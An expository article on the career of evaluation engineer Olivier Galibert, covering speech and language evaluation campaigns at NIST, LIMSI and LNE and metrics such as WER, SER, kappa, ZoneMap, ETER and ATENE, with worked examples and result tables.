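# The career of Olivier Galibert, evaluation engineer at France's LNE

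## From NIST to LIMSI: building systems and having them tested, 1997 to 2009

Olivier Galibert is a French research engineer who tests artificial intelligence systems, most of them for speech and language, at the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's public laboratory for measurement, testing and certification. The online bibliography *Olivier Galibert* lists at least 63 papers under his name from 1997 to 2024. Before LNE he worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and then at LIMSI, a computer science laboratory of the French research agency CNRS at Orsay, near Paris. In those years he mostly built systems, some of which went through the kind of tests he later ran.

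LNE's *Evaluating artificial intelligence*, from May 2018, describes the laboratory as a "trusted third party" with a statutory duty of neutrality. This matters when several companies or research teams want their systems compared, since none of them can credibly evaluate its own. LNE has run research projects on the evaluation of language and other information-processing systems since 2008. In March 2018, a report on AI by the member of parliament Cédric Villani proposed recognising LNE as France's competent authority for evaluating AI systems.

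### What an evaluation campaign involves

Much of this testing takes the form of evaluation campaigns, in which several teams run their systems on the same unseen data. A campaign begins with a task narrow enough for a score to be meaningful, such as transcribing French news broadcasts. The organiser collects suitable data, gives the teams one part early to build and tune their systems, and keeps the rest as the test. Human annotators produce the reference, which is the set of correct answers for the test data. The organiser also announces the metric, the rule for turning differences between a system's output and the reference into a score. On the agreed day, the teams receive the test data without the reference, run their systems and send back the output. The organiser scores every output with the same program and compares the results. The comparison is unreliable if a team has already seen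 the test data or if the reference is full of mistakes.

For speech transcription, the traditional metric is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose the ten-word reference is "Jacques Chirac met the Senate in Paris on Monday morning" and a system produces "Jacques Chirac met Senate in Paris on a Sunday morning". It dropped "the", added "a" and turned "Monday" into "Sunday". That makes three errors in ten words, a WER of 30%. Because added words count as errors, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

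A different metric serves for named entities, the expressions in a text that name a person, place, organisation, date, amount or the like. The slot error rate (SER) is a weighted sum of errors divided by the number of entities in the reference:

SER = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …) / R

Each e is the number of errors of one type, each w is the weight of that type, and R is the number of entities in the reference. Weights vary between campaigns, but it is common to count a full error for an entity that the system missed or invented, and half an error for one that it found but misclassified. The sentence about Chirac contains a person, an organisation, a place and a date, so R is 4. A system that misses the date, labels the Senate as a place and gets the other two entities right scores (1 + 0.5) / 4, or 37.5%.

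### NIST: moving data from sensors

Galibert's earliest listed paper, from 1997, is about parallel programming, not speech. It describes YLC, a C++ version of Linda, a model in which parallel processes cooperate by putting data records into a shared store and taking them out again. YLC was meant to handle large records efficiently.

At NIST, Galibert also worked on moving bulky data between machines. The institute's Smart Space project studied rooms full of microphones, cameras and computers, and it needed a way to send the sensor data to the machines that would process it. Michel, Stanford and Galibert describe the resulting NIST Smart Data Flow system in *Network Transfer of Control Data*. NIST released the first version in 1999. The paper's acknowledgements credit Galibert with "a substantial majority of the core data flow software".

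The system has three parts. Clients are small programs that each do one job, such as capturing video or finding a face. Flows are the streams of data that clients produce or consume, and a flow can have one producer and many consumers. Servers, one on each machine, carry the flows between clients. To send a video frame, a client requests a block of memory from its local server, copies the frame into it and returns it. The server passes the frame to subscribers on the same machine through shared memory, and to the servers of subscribers on other machines over the network. A receiving client waits for the next frame, reads it and releases it, and the server frees the memory once every reader has released the frame. Clients find flows by name and group, not by machine, so an operator can move a client to another computer without rewriting it.

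The paper's example is a room equipped to detect who is speaking and point a camera at them. The sensor is a straight row of 64 microphones, 1.5 cm apart. Sound from directly in front reaches all of them at the same time. Sound from an angle θ reaches each microphone later than its neighbour by d sin θ / c, where d is the spacing and c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. The delay between neighbours is at most about 44 millionths of a second. If a program shifts each channel to undo the delay for one angle and then adds the channels, sound from that angle reinforces itself while sound from elsewhere partly cancels. Engineers call this delay-and-sum beamforming. Above about 11 kHz, sounds from different directions become impossible to tell apart because half a wavelength is shorter than the spacing between microphones.

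Five clients share the work. The first captures the 64 channels. The second filters out low frequencies, whose wavelengths are too long for an array of this size to separate by direction. The third computes 61 beams, three degrees apart, and the energy in each. The fourth takes the direction of the beam with the most energy as the speaker's direction and issues a camera command, and the fifth turns the camera. One ordinary PC of the time could not handle the whole process, but the middle three clients could run on three computers or on a single fast one without changes to their code. The method finds only the loudest source, but Michel and colleagues suggest that more advanced analysis might separate people who speak at once.

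They acknowledge weaknesses in version 1. An operator had to start every server before any client, and could not add another server later. If one server failed, all the other servers and the clients shut down too. Still, the project had used it to record terabytes of meetings, with over two hundred microphones, five cameras and about fifteen machines producing a gigabyte a minute.

The project's main purpose was to produce the recordings. *The NIST Smart Space and Meeting Room Projects* (Stanford, Garofolo and colleagues, 2003), a conference paper that Galibert co-wrote, describes a plan to produce annotated recordings and measurement algorithms for "smart" meeting rooms and share both with other researchers. According to NIST, the microphone arrays were to help its partners develop systems to recognize speech, identify speakers, and locate and separate sound sources, and the project also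 worked on measuring the signal quality of speech. In evaluation terms, NIST was supplying the data, the reference and some of the metrics, and Galibert's software was used at the first stage of that process.

Neither paper gives the dates of his stay. Michel and colleagues refer to "his time at the Smart Space Project" as already over, and by June 2005 his address was LIMSI.

### LIMSI: a telephone line for any question

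The 2005 address comes from *RITEL* (Galibert, Illouz and Rosset, 2005), the first description of the project that occupied much of his time at LIMSI. Spoken dialogue systems of the period could hold a fairly natural conversation, but only about one narrow subject, such as train times or tourist information. Question-answering systems accepted questions on any subject and returned a short answer instead of a list of documents, but they took one written question at a time. RITEL was meant to combine the two, so that a caller could ask about anything by phone and refine the search by talking.

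A call passed through a chain of components. One program detected when the caller was speaking, and a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 65,000 words transcribed the speech. A set of hand-written rules then marked the useful pieces. In "who wrote *The Red and the Black* in 1830", the rules tagged the question word, the title, the date, and the fact that the question concerned an author. A dialogue manager combined these with what the caller had said earlier, consulted a database if it had enough information, and otherwise asked for more detail. The last two components composed a sentence and spoke it. A caller who had just learned that Paris is the capital of France could ask "who is its president" and hear Jacques Chirac's name. A caller who wanted "information about the UN" was asked to be more precise.

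The speech recogniser, the first component in the system, was the hardest. Galibert and colleagues estimated that a dialogue system needed a recogniser with an error rate of around 20%, and that no existing recogniser could achieve this with a large vocabulary, in real time, for any speaker, over the telephone. They planned to let the recogniser adapt to the speaker and the topic during the call, and to ask the caller to spell a word if necessary.

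RITEL was also meant to handle questions with too many answers. A web search for the president of the United States might return George W. Bush, Bill Clinton, the fictional President Bartlet from a television series, and "Satan". Each candidate answer would have a confidence score and a theme, and RITEL would tell the caller that it had answers from politics, fiction and people's opinions, and ask which they wanted. Most of this was still only planned in 2005. The first version of the dialogue manager did little except keep callers talking, to collect speech for later work. Between September 2004 and January 2005, thirteen people made 369 calls, only some of which ended in an answer. The calls yielded 3 hours 40 minutes of speech and 3,300 utterances.

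The third author was Sophie Rosset. Her long collaboration with Galibert began with this paper, and they were still publishing together in 2022. Rosset became a CNRS research director at LIMSI, and on her publications page, *Sophie Rosset*, she says she now heads LISN, LIMSI's successor.

Work on RITEL went in two directions. One concerned follow-up questions, which make sense only after an earlier question, like the one about "its president". *Follow-up question handling in the IMIX and Ritel systems* (van Schooten, op den Akker and colleagues, 2007) compared how RITEL and a Dutch system handled them. Galibert co-wrote the paper as a member of LIMSI's Spoken Language Processing Group.

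The other was a user test, reported in *An Evaluation of Spoken and Textual Interaction in the RITEL Interactive Question Answering System* (Toney, Rosset and colleagues, 2008), in which people used RITEL both by voice and by keyboard. Users did not perceive a significant difference in how well the two versions performed, but they asked many more questions in a typical typed dialogue, which their opinions alone would not have revealed. Typing may have made it easier to explore a subject, or users may have been asking again after a first attempt failed.

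Galibert wrote his doctoral thesis on the same subject. Its French title means roughly "approaches and methods for automatic question answering suited to an interactive, open-domain setting". *Questions-Réponses en domaine ouvert* (Foucault, 2013), a later LIMSI thesis supervised by Rosset, lists it as a 2009 thesis of Université Paris-Sud. Foucault cites Galibert's thesis for nearly every stage of a question-answering system, from analysing the question to evaluating the answers, and was still using RITEL four years later, on 500,000 web pages. The sources do not document Galibert's earlier education.

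### QAst: answers from transcripts of speech

From 2007 to 2009, LIMSI's question-answering systems also had outside tests in the QAst (Question Answering on Speech Transcripts) campaigns. These were part of CLEF, a European series of evaluations for search technology. The systems had to find answers to written questions in recordings of people talking.

*Evaluation Protocol and Tools for Question-Answering on Speech Transcripts*, by Moreau, Hamon and colleagues, describes the procedure. The material included English lectures and meetings, French broadcast news, and European Parliament debates in English and Spanish. For each collection, the teams received an exact manual transcript and one to three automatic ones, with word error rates from about 11% to 38%. They had 50 practice questions per collection. They then had a week to answer the 100 test questions, giving up to five ranked answers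 to each and naming the document that supported each answer.

Two native speakers judged each answer from the exact transcripts as right, wrong, inexact (too long or incomplete) or unsupported (correct, but not backed up by the document). Automatic transcripts needed another method because the recogniser could garble the answer itself. In one sample, "Southern Methodist University" became "Southern at the University". Annotators noted the start and end times of each correct answer in the recording, and a script accepted any answer whose start and end both fell within about 0.6 to 0.76 seconds of those times. A person then checked the script's decisions.

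The campaigns used two metrics. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the first answer is right. Mean reciprocal rank also gives partial credit for right answers lower in the list. Each question scores 1 if its first right answer is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the metric is the average of these scores.

Speech recognition errors lowered accuracy substantially, but unevenly. On French news in 2008, the best accuracy was 45% with the exact transcript. With automatic transcripts, it was 41% at a word error rate of 11.9%, 25% at 23.9%, and 21% at 35.4%. Accuracy therefore fell 16 points between the first and second error rates, but only four between the second and third, although the two increases in errors were almost the same size.

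LIMSI entered its own systems in these campaigns while its researchers helped write the official overviews. Rosset and another LIMSI researcher co-wrote the overview of the 2008 round, in which five sites took part (Turmo, Comas and colleagues). In 2009 Galibert co-wrote both the official overview and *The LIMSI Participation in the QAst 2009 Track* (Bernard, Rosset and colleagues, 2009), LIMSI's account of its own entry. Such an overlap is awkward for a neutral comparison, though it helped that the teams sent their answers to ELDA, a separate agency for language data and evaluation.

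### Had the questions become harder?

Many scores fell in 2009, after the organisers changed how they collected questions. In earlier years, one person read the documents and wrote questions about them. In 2009, native speakers read an extract and then asked aloud about related things it did not contain, which was closer to how people really ask questions. The lower scores could therefore have come from worse systems or harder questions, and the organisers could not track progress without knowing which.

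Galibert, Rosset and colleagues tried to find out in a 2010 paper, *A question–answer distance measure to investigate QA system progress*. Its first author, Guillaume Bernard, was then a doctoral student at LIMSI, and his 2011 thesis concerned the re-ranking of candidate answers. The team first ruled out speech as the cause, since LIMSI's system did about as well on the spoken questions as on tidied written versions, except for a four-point gap in English. Then they measured how far a question's key terms are from its answer in the document. For each occurrence of the correct answer, they averaged the number of words between it and each key term, and they kept the lowest average. For "Which Belgian organization has been declared criminal?", the answer "Vlaams Blok" is 10 words from "Belgian", 1 from "criminal" and 2 from "organization", an average of about 4. A long distance causes trouble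 because these systems look for answers inside short passages, which may not include the answer.

| | French | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSI's 2008 system, 2008 questions | 45% | 33% | 33% |
| LIMSI's 2009 system, 2008 questions | 50% | 52% | 56% |
| LIMSI's 2009 system, 2009 written questions | 28% | 27% | 36% |
| Average distance in words, 2008 questions | 45 | 97 | 381 |
| Average distance in words, 2009 questions | 143 | 136 | 22 |

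The 2009 system beat its predecessor on the old questions in all three languages but scored at least twenty points lower on the new ones. The distance had increased in French and English, consistent with the hypothesis, but had fallen sharply in Spanish. Bernard and colleagues suggest that LIMSI had set the length of its passages using the 2008 questions, which made them too short for the new French and English questions and too long for the Spanish ones, where they let in too many wrong candidates. This is possible, but it means that either an increase or a decrease in distance could explain a lower score. They concede that distance cannot be the only cause. The averages are also unreliable, with standard deviations two to three times as large as the means.

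The Spanish figures can be read more simply. LIMSI had tuned its 2009 system on the 2008 questions, so the scores in the second row are inflated, and some drop was likely on any new set. It is fairer to compare the first and third rows, where each system was tested on questions new to it. French then loses 17 points, English loses 6 and Spanish *gains* 3, the order one would expect from the distances. Three languages are too few to prove anything, though, and the figures are in some doubt. For answers drawn from the exact transcripts, Moreau and colleagues give 36% as the best English score of 2009 and 28% as the best Spanish one, almost the reverse of LIMSI's own results, so the languages may be swapped in one of the two papers.

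Organisers can make a more modest use of the measure without settling the cause. When preparing a new set of questions, they can compute the distances beforehand to see whether the set resembles last year's. By the time the paper appeared, Galibert was working on the organisers' side. The paper lists Bernard and Rosset at LIMSI and Galibert at LNE, where he would help run the evaluations of Quaero, a French research programme on multimedia and multilingual documents.

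## Running evaluation campaigns at LNE

Galibert moved from LIMSI to LNE between June 2009, the date of his LIMSI thesis, and May 2010, when a conference on language resources in Malta published two of his papers on the same evaluation, one from an entrant's side and one from the organisers'. *Hybrid Citation Extraction from Patents* (Galibert, Rosset and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that LIMSI entered in one task of Quaero's 2009 evaluation of entity detection. It gives his address as LIMSI, with a footnote that he "is now affiliated at LNE". *Named and specific entity detection in varied data* (Galibert, Quintard and colleagues, 2010) reports on the whole evaluation and gives only his LNE address, at Trappes near Paris. He had probably worked on the system at LIMSI and changed employer before either paper came out.

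### Quaero in 2009: four tasks, sixteen systems

Quaero required regular internal tests of the technologies its partners were developing. Four partners took part in this one: LIMSI, the agricultural research institute INRA, and the companies Jouve and Synapse Développement. Each entered one system in each of four tasks:

- finding people, places, organisations, functions, products, amounts and times in French broadcast news, with data from an earlier French campaign called ESTER 2;
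- finding people, places and organisations in scanned 1920 issues of the newspaper *Le Temps*;
- finding gene and protein names in English abstracts about bacteria;
- finding citations of other patents, and of articles and books, in English-language patents.

The main metric was the slot error rate (SER). An entity with only the wrong type or only the wrong boundaries counted as half a point, and any other error counted as a full point.

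| SER, 2009 (lower is better) | LIMSI | Jouve | INRA | Synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, exact transcript | 30.9% | 75.4% | 43.9% | 9.9% |
| News, automatic transcript with about 10% word errors | 45.3% | 60.4% | 57.6% | 44.9% |
| Newspapers of 1920 | 56.7% | 61.0% | 80.1% | 69.3% |
| Genes and proteins | 26.3% | 27.4% | 29.1% | 51.9% |
| Patent citations | 33.1% | 36.7% | 44.9% | 48.7% |

Synapse led LIMSI by 21 points on the exact transcripts but by only half a point on the automatic ones. Its system relied on large dictionaries and a full grammatical analysis of each sentence, so every misrecognised word hurt its performance. The scores on exact transcripts were therefore a poor guide for anyone choosing a system for real broadcasts.

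Jouve's 75.4% error rate is odd because its system did better on the automatic transcripts than on the exact ones. A bug in the last processing step had deleted many of the system's correct annotations. Fixing it lowered the error rate to 29.4%.

The evaluation was less independent than LNE's later role might suggest. Jouve had annotated the newspapers and patents, and INRA the abstracts, so two of the four competitors had produced the references used to score everyone. LIMSI came first on all three, so neither annotator won on its own data. The official report's lead author had helped build LIMSI's patent system, and LIMSI's newspaper system ran on a rule engine that Galibert had described in his thesis.

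### What a wrong bracket costs

LIMSI's patent system used hand-written rules to find citations of patents, because patent numbers have regular forms and appear with clues such as a country code or the word "patent". References to articles vary more, so the system used a statistical model to label each word as the beginning of a citation, the inside of one, or neither. It then merged the two outputs, which almost never conflicted.

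The system found most of the citations but often marked their boundaries differently from the reference. On the test set of 760 patents, Galibert and colleagues counted 12,231 correct citations, 1,921 missed citations, 898 false detections, and 10,276 citations with the right type but wrong boundaries. The SER is 33.1% if each boundary error counts as half an error and 54.2% if it counts as a full error. If boundary errors are ignored, the same counts give about 12%.

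Many of these errors were faults in the reference. Its annotators had worked for patent examiners, who only need to see that a citation is there. In one document, the closing bracket after a year fell inside one citation and outside the next. Some annotations included "US Patent No." and others only the number, and inventors' names were included just as inconsistently. LIMSI's team suggested ignoring boundaries for this use and described its lead over Jouve as barely significant.

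The half point does not suit every task either. A stray "the" rarely changes which organisation a phrase names, but a shortened gene name can be the name of another gene. Galibert and colleagues therefore thought a full point would be fairer for genes, though they published the scores with the half point.

Ludovic Quintard, the second author of the campaign report, also worked at LNE. He was first author and Galibert second on a 2010 paper about another Quaero test, in which systems answered questions using about 2.5 million web documents in English and another 2.5 million in French.

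### Entities with parts

The organisers redefined named entities for the next round, in 2010. Galibert, Rosset and colleagues (2011) describe the new scheme in *Structured and Extended Named Entity Evaluation in Automatic Speech Transcriptions*. It has seven main types, 32 subtypes, and components inside each entity. In "new minister of the budget, François Baroin", the first five words form a function. Inside it, "new" is a qualifier, "minister" is the kind of function, and "budget" is an administration. François Baroin is a person, made up of a first name and a last name. One entity can also be marked on top of another. "Russia" is a country, and annotators also mark it as an administration if the sentence means the Russian government. The purpose was to build a database of facts from the news, where knowing what a minister is in charge of is more useful than knowing only that the minister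 exists.

The usual way of scoring did not work for nested entities. In a flat scheme, each word belongs to at most one entity, so a program can compare the system's entity with the reference's directly. With nesting, a word may belong to three or four elements on each side, and it is no longer obvious which ones to compare. The LNE and LIMSI team borrowed an idea from the scoring of speaker diarization, the task of working out who speaks when. Each element in the reference is paired with at most one in the system's output, the two must share at least one word, and if one element contains another, their counterparts may not be nested the other way round. The program uses the permitted pairing that gives the fewest errors, so ambiguous matches are resolved in the system's favour. There are too many pairings to list, so the program moves through the text and discards partial pairings that can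 no longer lead to the best result. People can inspect the chosen pairs afterwards.

The team also had to decide how to score entity systems on automatic transcripts, where the speech recogniser might have garbled a name. They took the correct entities from the exact transcript, so a system could lose points for missing a garbled name. They decided against annotating the automatic transcript itself because annotators would keep disagreeing about garbled text and because users care about what was actually said. As in QAst, they located each entity in the automatic transcript by its time in the recording, with some tolerance. If several word boundaries were close enough to the right time, any of them counted as correct.

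In one recording, the actor Benoît Magimel's name was transcribed as "Benoît magie mais". The reference has three elements: the person, the first name and the last name. All the systems marked only "Benoît", as both a person and a first name. The first name was correct, the person had the wrong boundaries and the last name was missing, which counts as 1.5 errors in 3 elements, or a SER of 50%. A system that guessed "magie mais" stood for a surname would have scored perfectly.

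Three teams took part, each with one system. The paper does not name them.

| SER, 2010 | Exact transcript | Automatic, 21.0% word errors | Automatic, 21.6% | Automatic, 27.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 48.9% | 71.4% | 68.3% | 75.2% |
| Team 2 | 33.3% | 61.1% | 59.3% | 63.2% |
| Team 3 | 41.0% | 72.2% | 70.7% | 72.9% |

These rates are higher than the best of 2009, but the task was harder and the two sets of figures are not comparable. Debates and talk shows, which were absent from the training data, were harder for the systems than news. The middle columns show that all three systems did better on the transcript with slightly more word errors. The differences are small, but they suggest that word error rate is a poor guide to how useful a transcript will be for finding entities, a problem Galibert and his colleagues later returned to.

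### Newspapers of December 1890

The same team then applied the scheme to much older text. *Structured Named Entities in two distinct press corpora* (Rosset, Grouin and colleagues, 2012) describes 76 issues of *Le Temps*, *La Croix* and *Le Figaro* from December 1890, which the French National Library had scanned. Galibert and Juliette Kahn were the paper's two authors from LNE. The organisers kept 231 pages for training and 64 for the test. The test pages alone contained 33,083 entities and 40,432 components.

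Optical character recognition misread only 5% of the characters, but these errors affected 37% of the words. Annotators corrected only the entities. They had to keep the page image in view because some errors produced real French words, such as "touché" for the surname "Fouché". Where the software had joined an entity to the text around it, they used a special label for noisy text.

The age of the newspapers caused other difficulties. Annotators had to find out whether Tonkin, now part of Vietnam, was a country or a region in 1890, and whether "Lorys" was a first name or a surname. The newspapers also named people differently from modern broadcasts. Of their person entities, 44% included a title such as "M.", against 8% in the broadcasts, and 6% were a first name followed by a surname, against 52%. Rosset and colleagues found that a single rule based on the share of titles could distinguish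 a newspaper from a broadcast with 92% accuracy. A system trained on the broadcasts would therefore have to handle unfamiliar forms of names as well as misread characters.

Galibert was the first author of the 2012 paper on the evaluation campaign that used this collection.

### Do the annotators agree?

The usual way to check a reference is to have several people annotate the same text separately. If they agree, the instructions are probably clear and someone else could repeat the work. They can still agree and be wrong, though, if they share a misunderstanding.

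Raw agreement flatters the annotators because some of it would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common coefficient, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each annotator assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

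High raw agreement can be misleading when a category is rare. If two people check 1,000 pairs of gene names for cases where one name has replaced the other, and each marks 10 pairs with 5 in common, they agree on 990 pairs, so Pₒ is 0.99. Chance alone would give 0.98, because both say "no" nearly all the time, and kappa is therefore about 0.5. An older coefficient, S, assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely and gives 0.98 for the same annotations.

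Kappa also depends on how many "no" answers are counted, and in running text nobody knows how many places could have held an entity. In the example, kappa falls to −0.5 if only the 15 pairs that at least one person marked are counted, and rises towards 0.5 as unmarked pairs are added. That limit is the F-measure, the harmonic mean (a kind of average) of the share of the first person's marks that the second also made and the share of the second's marks that the first also made.

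Karën Fort, Galibert and two co-authors studied this effect in 2012 on real annotations of renamed genes in scientific abstracts, where the cases are sparse. They compared S, kappa and several related coefficients with the F-measure and the SER, and tested how the results changed when they built the table of agreements differently. They also proposed computing distances between categories to show which ones annotators often confuse. In a second study that year, Yann Mathet, Galibert, Kahn and others damaged a reference by known amounts and computed agreement between the damaged and original versions, so that an otherwise arbitrary score could be matched to an amount of damage.

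To check the annotation of the 1890 newspapers, two pairs of researchers annotated 255 blocks of text. Each pair settled its differences, then one team merged the results and compared them with the hired annotators' work to produce a final version. Rosset and colleagues put the hired annotators' agreement with that version between a kappa of 0.647, counting only the places that someone had marked, and an F-measure of 0.799. The true figure may be lower, since the final version drew partly on the annotations it was used to check. Even the upper value leaves plenty of disagreement, so small differences between two systems on such data should not carry much weight.

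### ETAPE: when two people talk at once

The 2011 ETAPE campaign continued the ESTER series with harder material. ISLRN's *ETAPE Evaluation Package* (2017), an entry in an international register of language resources, describes about 30 hours of French radio and television chosen for its unplanned and overlapping speech. The French National Research Agency funded ETAPE. The campaign's four tasks covered segmentation, transcription and information extraction, the last using Quaero's structured entities. Detecting overlapping speech was an exploratory task because there was little earlier work to build on.

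Galibert supplied participants with alignments, the files that link the transcript to the recording. He was the first author of the general account of the campaign in 2014, which gives the systems' results without naming the teams.

Overlaps made up 5.9% of the data, from 1.8% in news to 8.7% in debates. Their effect is easiest to see in speaker diarization. Its standard metric, the diarization error rate, is the total time a system missed, mistook for speech or assigned to the wrong speaker, divided by the total speaking time in the reference. When two people talk at once, both count. If two people talk for ten seconds and overlap for two of them, the reference contains twelve seconds of speaking time. A system that can identify only one speaker at a time will miss at least two of the twelve, so its error rate will be at least 17%. By the same calculation, its error rate on the debates would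 be at least about 8%, assuming no more than two people ever spoke at once.

By default, the standard scoring tool from NIST, Galibert's first recorded employer, ignores a quarter of a second on either side of each boundary in the reference, since nobody can place a boundary exactly. Half of the overlaps in ETAPE's training data lasted less than 0.72 seconds. For an overlap of that length, the tool ignores half a second and scores the remaining 0.22, so a system could mishandle most short interruptions with little effect on its score.

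The campaign also had a "cross-show" condition, in which systems had to recognise when the same person spoke in more than one programme.

### REPERE: who is in the picture?

In REPERE, a challenge with yearly campaigns from 2012 to 2014, systems had to identify the people in French television programmes. A face, a voice or a caption may each reveal who someone is, but systems had to combine the three because they often do not coincide. For example, a presenter can talk over pictures of a minister, and a caption can name a guest several seconds after she has started speaking.

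The main score worked like the SER. At chosen moments in the video, the reference listed who was visible and who was speaking. The organisers counted the people whom a system had missed, invented or misnamed, and divided that count by the number of people listed in the reference.

The trial run took place at the start of 2012, with six hours of annotated video. Aude Giraudel was first author of the paper presenting the corpus and the special tools and instructions for annotating it, and Kahn was first author of the paper on the first results. Galibert and Quintard co-wrote both. Giraudel also co-wrote the 2012 paper on the ETAPE corpus, and Kahn kept working with Galibert on error measures. Author order is the main evidence for who led each part of the work, but it does not show who designed the metric or wrote the scoring software.

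### MAURDOR and the ZoneMap metric

With MAURDOR, LNE moved from evaluating systems on broadcasts to evaluating them on paper documents. The systems processed scanned letters, forms and other documents, printed and handwritten, in French, English and Arabic. They had to divide each page into zones, classify each zone, distinguish handwriting from print, identify the language, recognize the text and determine how the zones were related.

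Page segmentation is hard to score because a sensible result may divide the page differently from the reference. One system might return a single block where the reference has two paragraphs, while another might return every line separately. Counting zones would penalise both heavily even though they found all the text. ZoneMap, the metric that Galibert, Kahn and Ilya Oparin published, compares areas instead. It links zones in the output to the reference zones they overlap, strongest links first, and sorts the resulting groups into five cases: a match, a miss, a false alarm, one zone split into several, or several merged into one. Each group receives one error for the area the system got wrong and another for giving a zone the wrong type, with weights the organiser can set. The final score is the total error divided by the area of the reference zones.

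Suppose a letter has two paragraphs of 100 square centimetres each and a signature of 10. A system that misses a paragraph has an error of 100/210, or 48%. One that misses the signature has an error of only 5%. This weighting is reasonable if the aim is to recover the text, but much less so if someone needs to know whether the letter was signed.

### Later use of the corpora

Other projects have adopted or adapted the Quaero annotation scheme since the programme ended. The guidelines of NewsEye, a European project on historical newspapers, derive from those of Impresso, another newspaper project, which derive from Quaero's. FENEC, a small French corpus of several text genres described in papers from 2022 and 2024, also follows the Quaero scheme.

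The data remain in catalogues. ELRA's *Quaero Old Press Extended Named Entity corpus* includes the newspapers and their page images, though it dates the issues to 1890–1891. The ETAPE package includes the scoring tools and the campaign's results, so anyone can test a new system against the old ones. In 2023 the open-source project pyannote released a diarization model trained partly on REPERE recordings. It is unclear from the record whether researchers still used the Quaero, ETAPE or MAURDOR data in 2025 and 2026. The scores above come from systems that predate the large language models now used for much of this work.

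## Measuring the errors that matter for a task

In Quaero's 2010 test, all three entity systems did better on a transcript with slightly more word errors. Many of Galibert's papers from 2014 to 2018 deal with the reason, which is that the word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight, whether or not the task depends on it.

Two speech recognisers transcribe the nine-word sentence "the minister met Anne Martin in Lyon on Monday". One gets "the" and "on" wrong, and the other gets "Martin" and "Lyon" wrong. Both have a WER of 2/9, or 22%. The first transcript still shows who met whom, where and when, but the second has lost the place and half of the person's name.

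NIST had run into this problem in the 1990s. *Estimation de la qualité d'un système de reconnaissance de la parole* (Galibert, Camelin and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1998 test in which word errors and entity errors mostly rose together, but the recogniser that led to the best entity score was only fifth by WER. One remedy from that period is the named entity word error rate (NE-WER), which counts only errors on words inside entities. Garofolo and Stanford, who helped describe it, were later Galibert's co-authors on the meeting-room project. If "minister" counts as an entity, the example has five entity words, so the first transcript has a NE-WER of 0% and the second 40%.

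Galibert worked further on the problem with Mohamed Ameur Ben Jannet, whose 2015 doctoral thesis at Université Paris-Sud was about evaluating transcripts for particular applications. Rosset and the speech researcher Martine Adda-Decker were regular co-authors.

### ETER: partial credit for entities with parts

The group first needed a good way to score the entities, which were the final result. The 2010 test had scored each structured entity and each of its components as separate items, so an entity with many components counted more than a simple one.

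Ben Jannet, Adda-Decker and colleagues (2014) proposed the Entity Tree Error Rate in *ETER*:

ETER = (I + D + ΣE) / N

I is the number of entities the system wrongly added, D the number it missed, and N the number in the reference. E is the error on an entity the system found, and it combines mistakes in the entity's type and in its components.

Suppose the reference contains two entities made up of five items: "Anne Martin", a person with a first and a last name, and "Lyon", a town with a name. Under the older slot error rate (SER), missing Anne Martin gives an error of 3/5, or 60%, and missing Lyon gives 2/5, or 40%. Under ETER, missing either one gives 1/2, or 50%. Now suppose a system finds both entities but fails to mark "Martin" as a last name. If type and components each make up half of E, the error on the person is 0.25, so ETER is 0.25/2, or 12.5%, while SER is 1/5, or 20%.

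Ben Jannet and colleagues compared the two metrics on constructed examples and on results from the ETAPE campaign. ETER suits anyone who wants to know how many facts a system recovered, because a minister with a long title counts no more than one with a short title. The size of the penalty for a wrong component is still a matter of judgement, as were the half points in Quaero.

### ATENE: estimating the harm in a transcript

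ETER can score entities found in an automatic transcript, but only after someone has run an entity system on it. The group wanted to judge the transcript itself. They raised the question in June 2014 in a French conference paper, *Comment évaluer la qualité des transcriptions automatiques pour la détection d'entités nommées ?* Ben Jannet, Galibert and colleagues (2015) then proposed a metric, ATENE (Automatic Transcription Evaluation for Named Entity), in *How to evaluate ASR output for named entity recognition?* (ASR is automatic speech recognition).

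ATENE relies on a simple statistical classifier, which learns from exact transcripts with annotated entities. For each word, the classifier estimates the probability of every possible label, such as "start of a place" or "no entity", from the word, its neighbours, and its first and last letters. The margin measures how easy the right label is to pick out:

M = P(right label) − P(most likely wrong label)

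The metric compares the margins in the automatic transcript with those at the same positions in the exact one. A lower margin in the automatic transcript means the recogniser has made the entity harder to find. A program matches the positions using word times, as in the 2010 test, and then picks the stretch of automatic transcript that sounds most like the entity.

The score has two parts. L, for lost or misclassified entities, is the average change in margin at the start and end of every entity. F, for false entities, concerns the stretches of text between entities. In each stretch, the program finds the word with the lowest margin for "no entity". If that margin is positive, a false entity is unlikely and the stretch gets a value of 1. Otherwise it keeps the negative margin. F is the average change in this value. The final score is

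ATENE = −100 × (L + F) / 2

so 0 means no harm and higher scores are worse.

A third transcript of the example is "the minister Metz Anne Martin and Lyon on Monday". Two words are wrong, so its WER is again 22%, but both are outside the entities, so its NE-WER is 0%. Suppose the classifier originally gave "Lyon" a probability of 0.8 as a place and 0.1 as no entity, a margin of 0.7. After "and", "Lyon" might be a second person, so the probabilities become 0.5 for a place and 0.4 for a person, and the margin falls to 0.1. The sentence has four entities and so eight boundaries, and the margin falls by 0.6 at two of them, so L is −1.2/8, or −0.15. "Metz" looks like a city, so the value of its stretch falls from 1 to, say, −0.6. There are four such stretches, so F is −1.6/4, or −0.4. If nothing else changes, ATENE is 27.5.

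Ben Jannet and colleagues tested the metrics on 15 broadcasts from ETAPE. They had six automatic transcripts of each broadcast, five from individual recognisers and one that combined recognisers' outputs. Seven entity systems had processed every transcript. For each entity system, they ranked the transcripts by ETER and used Spearman's correlation to check how well each metric reproduced the ranking. The correlation is 1 for the same order, around 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for the reverse.

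| Correlation with the ETER ranking | WER | NE-WER | ATENE | ATENE using capital letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity system 1 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Entity system 3 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Average of all seven | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

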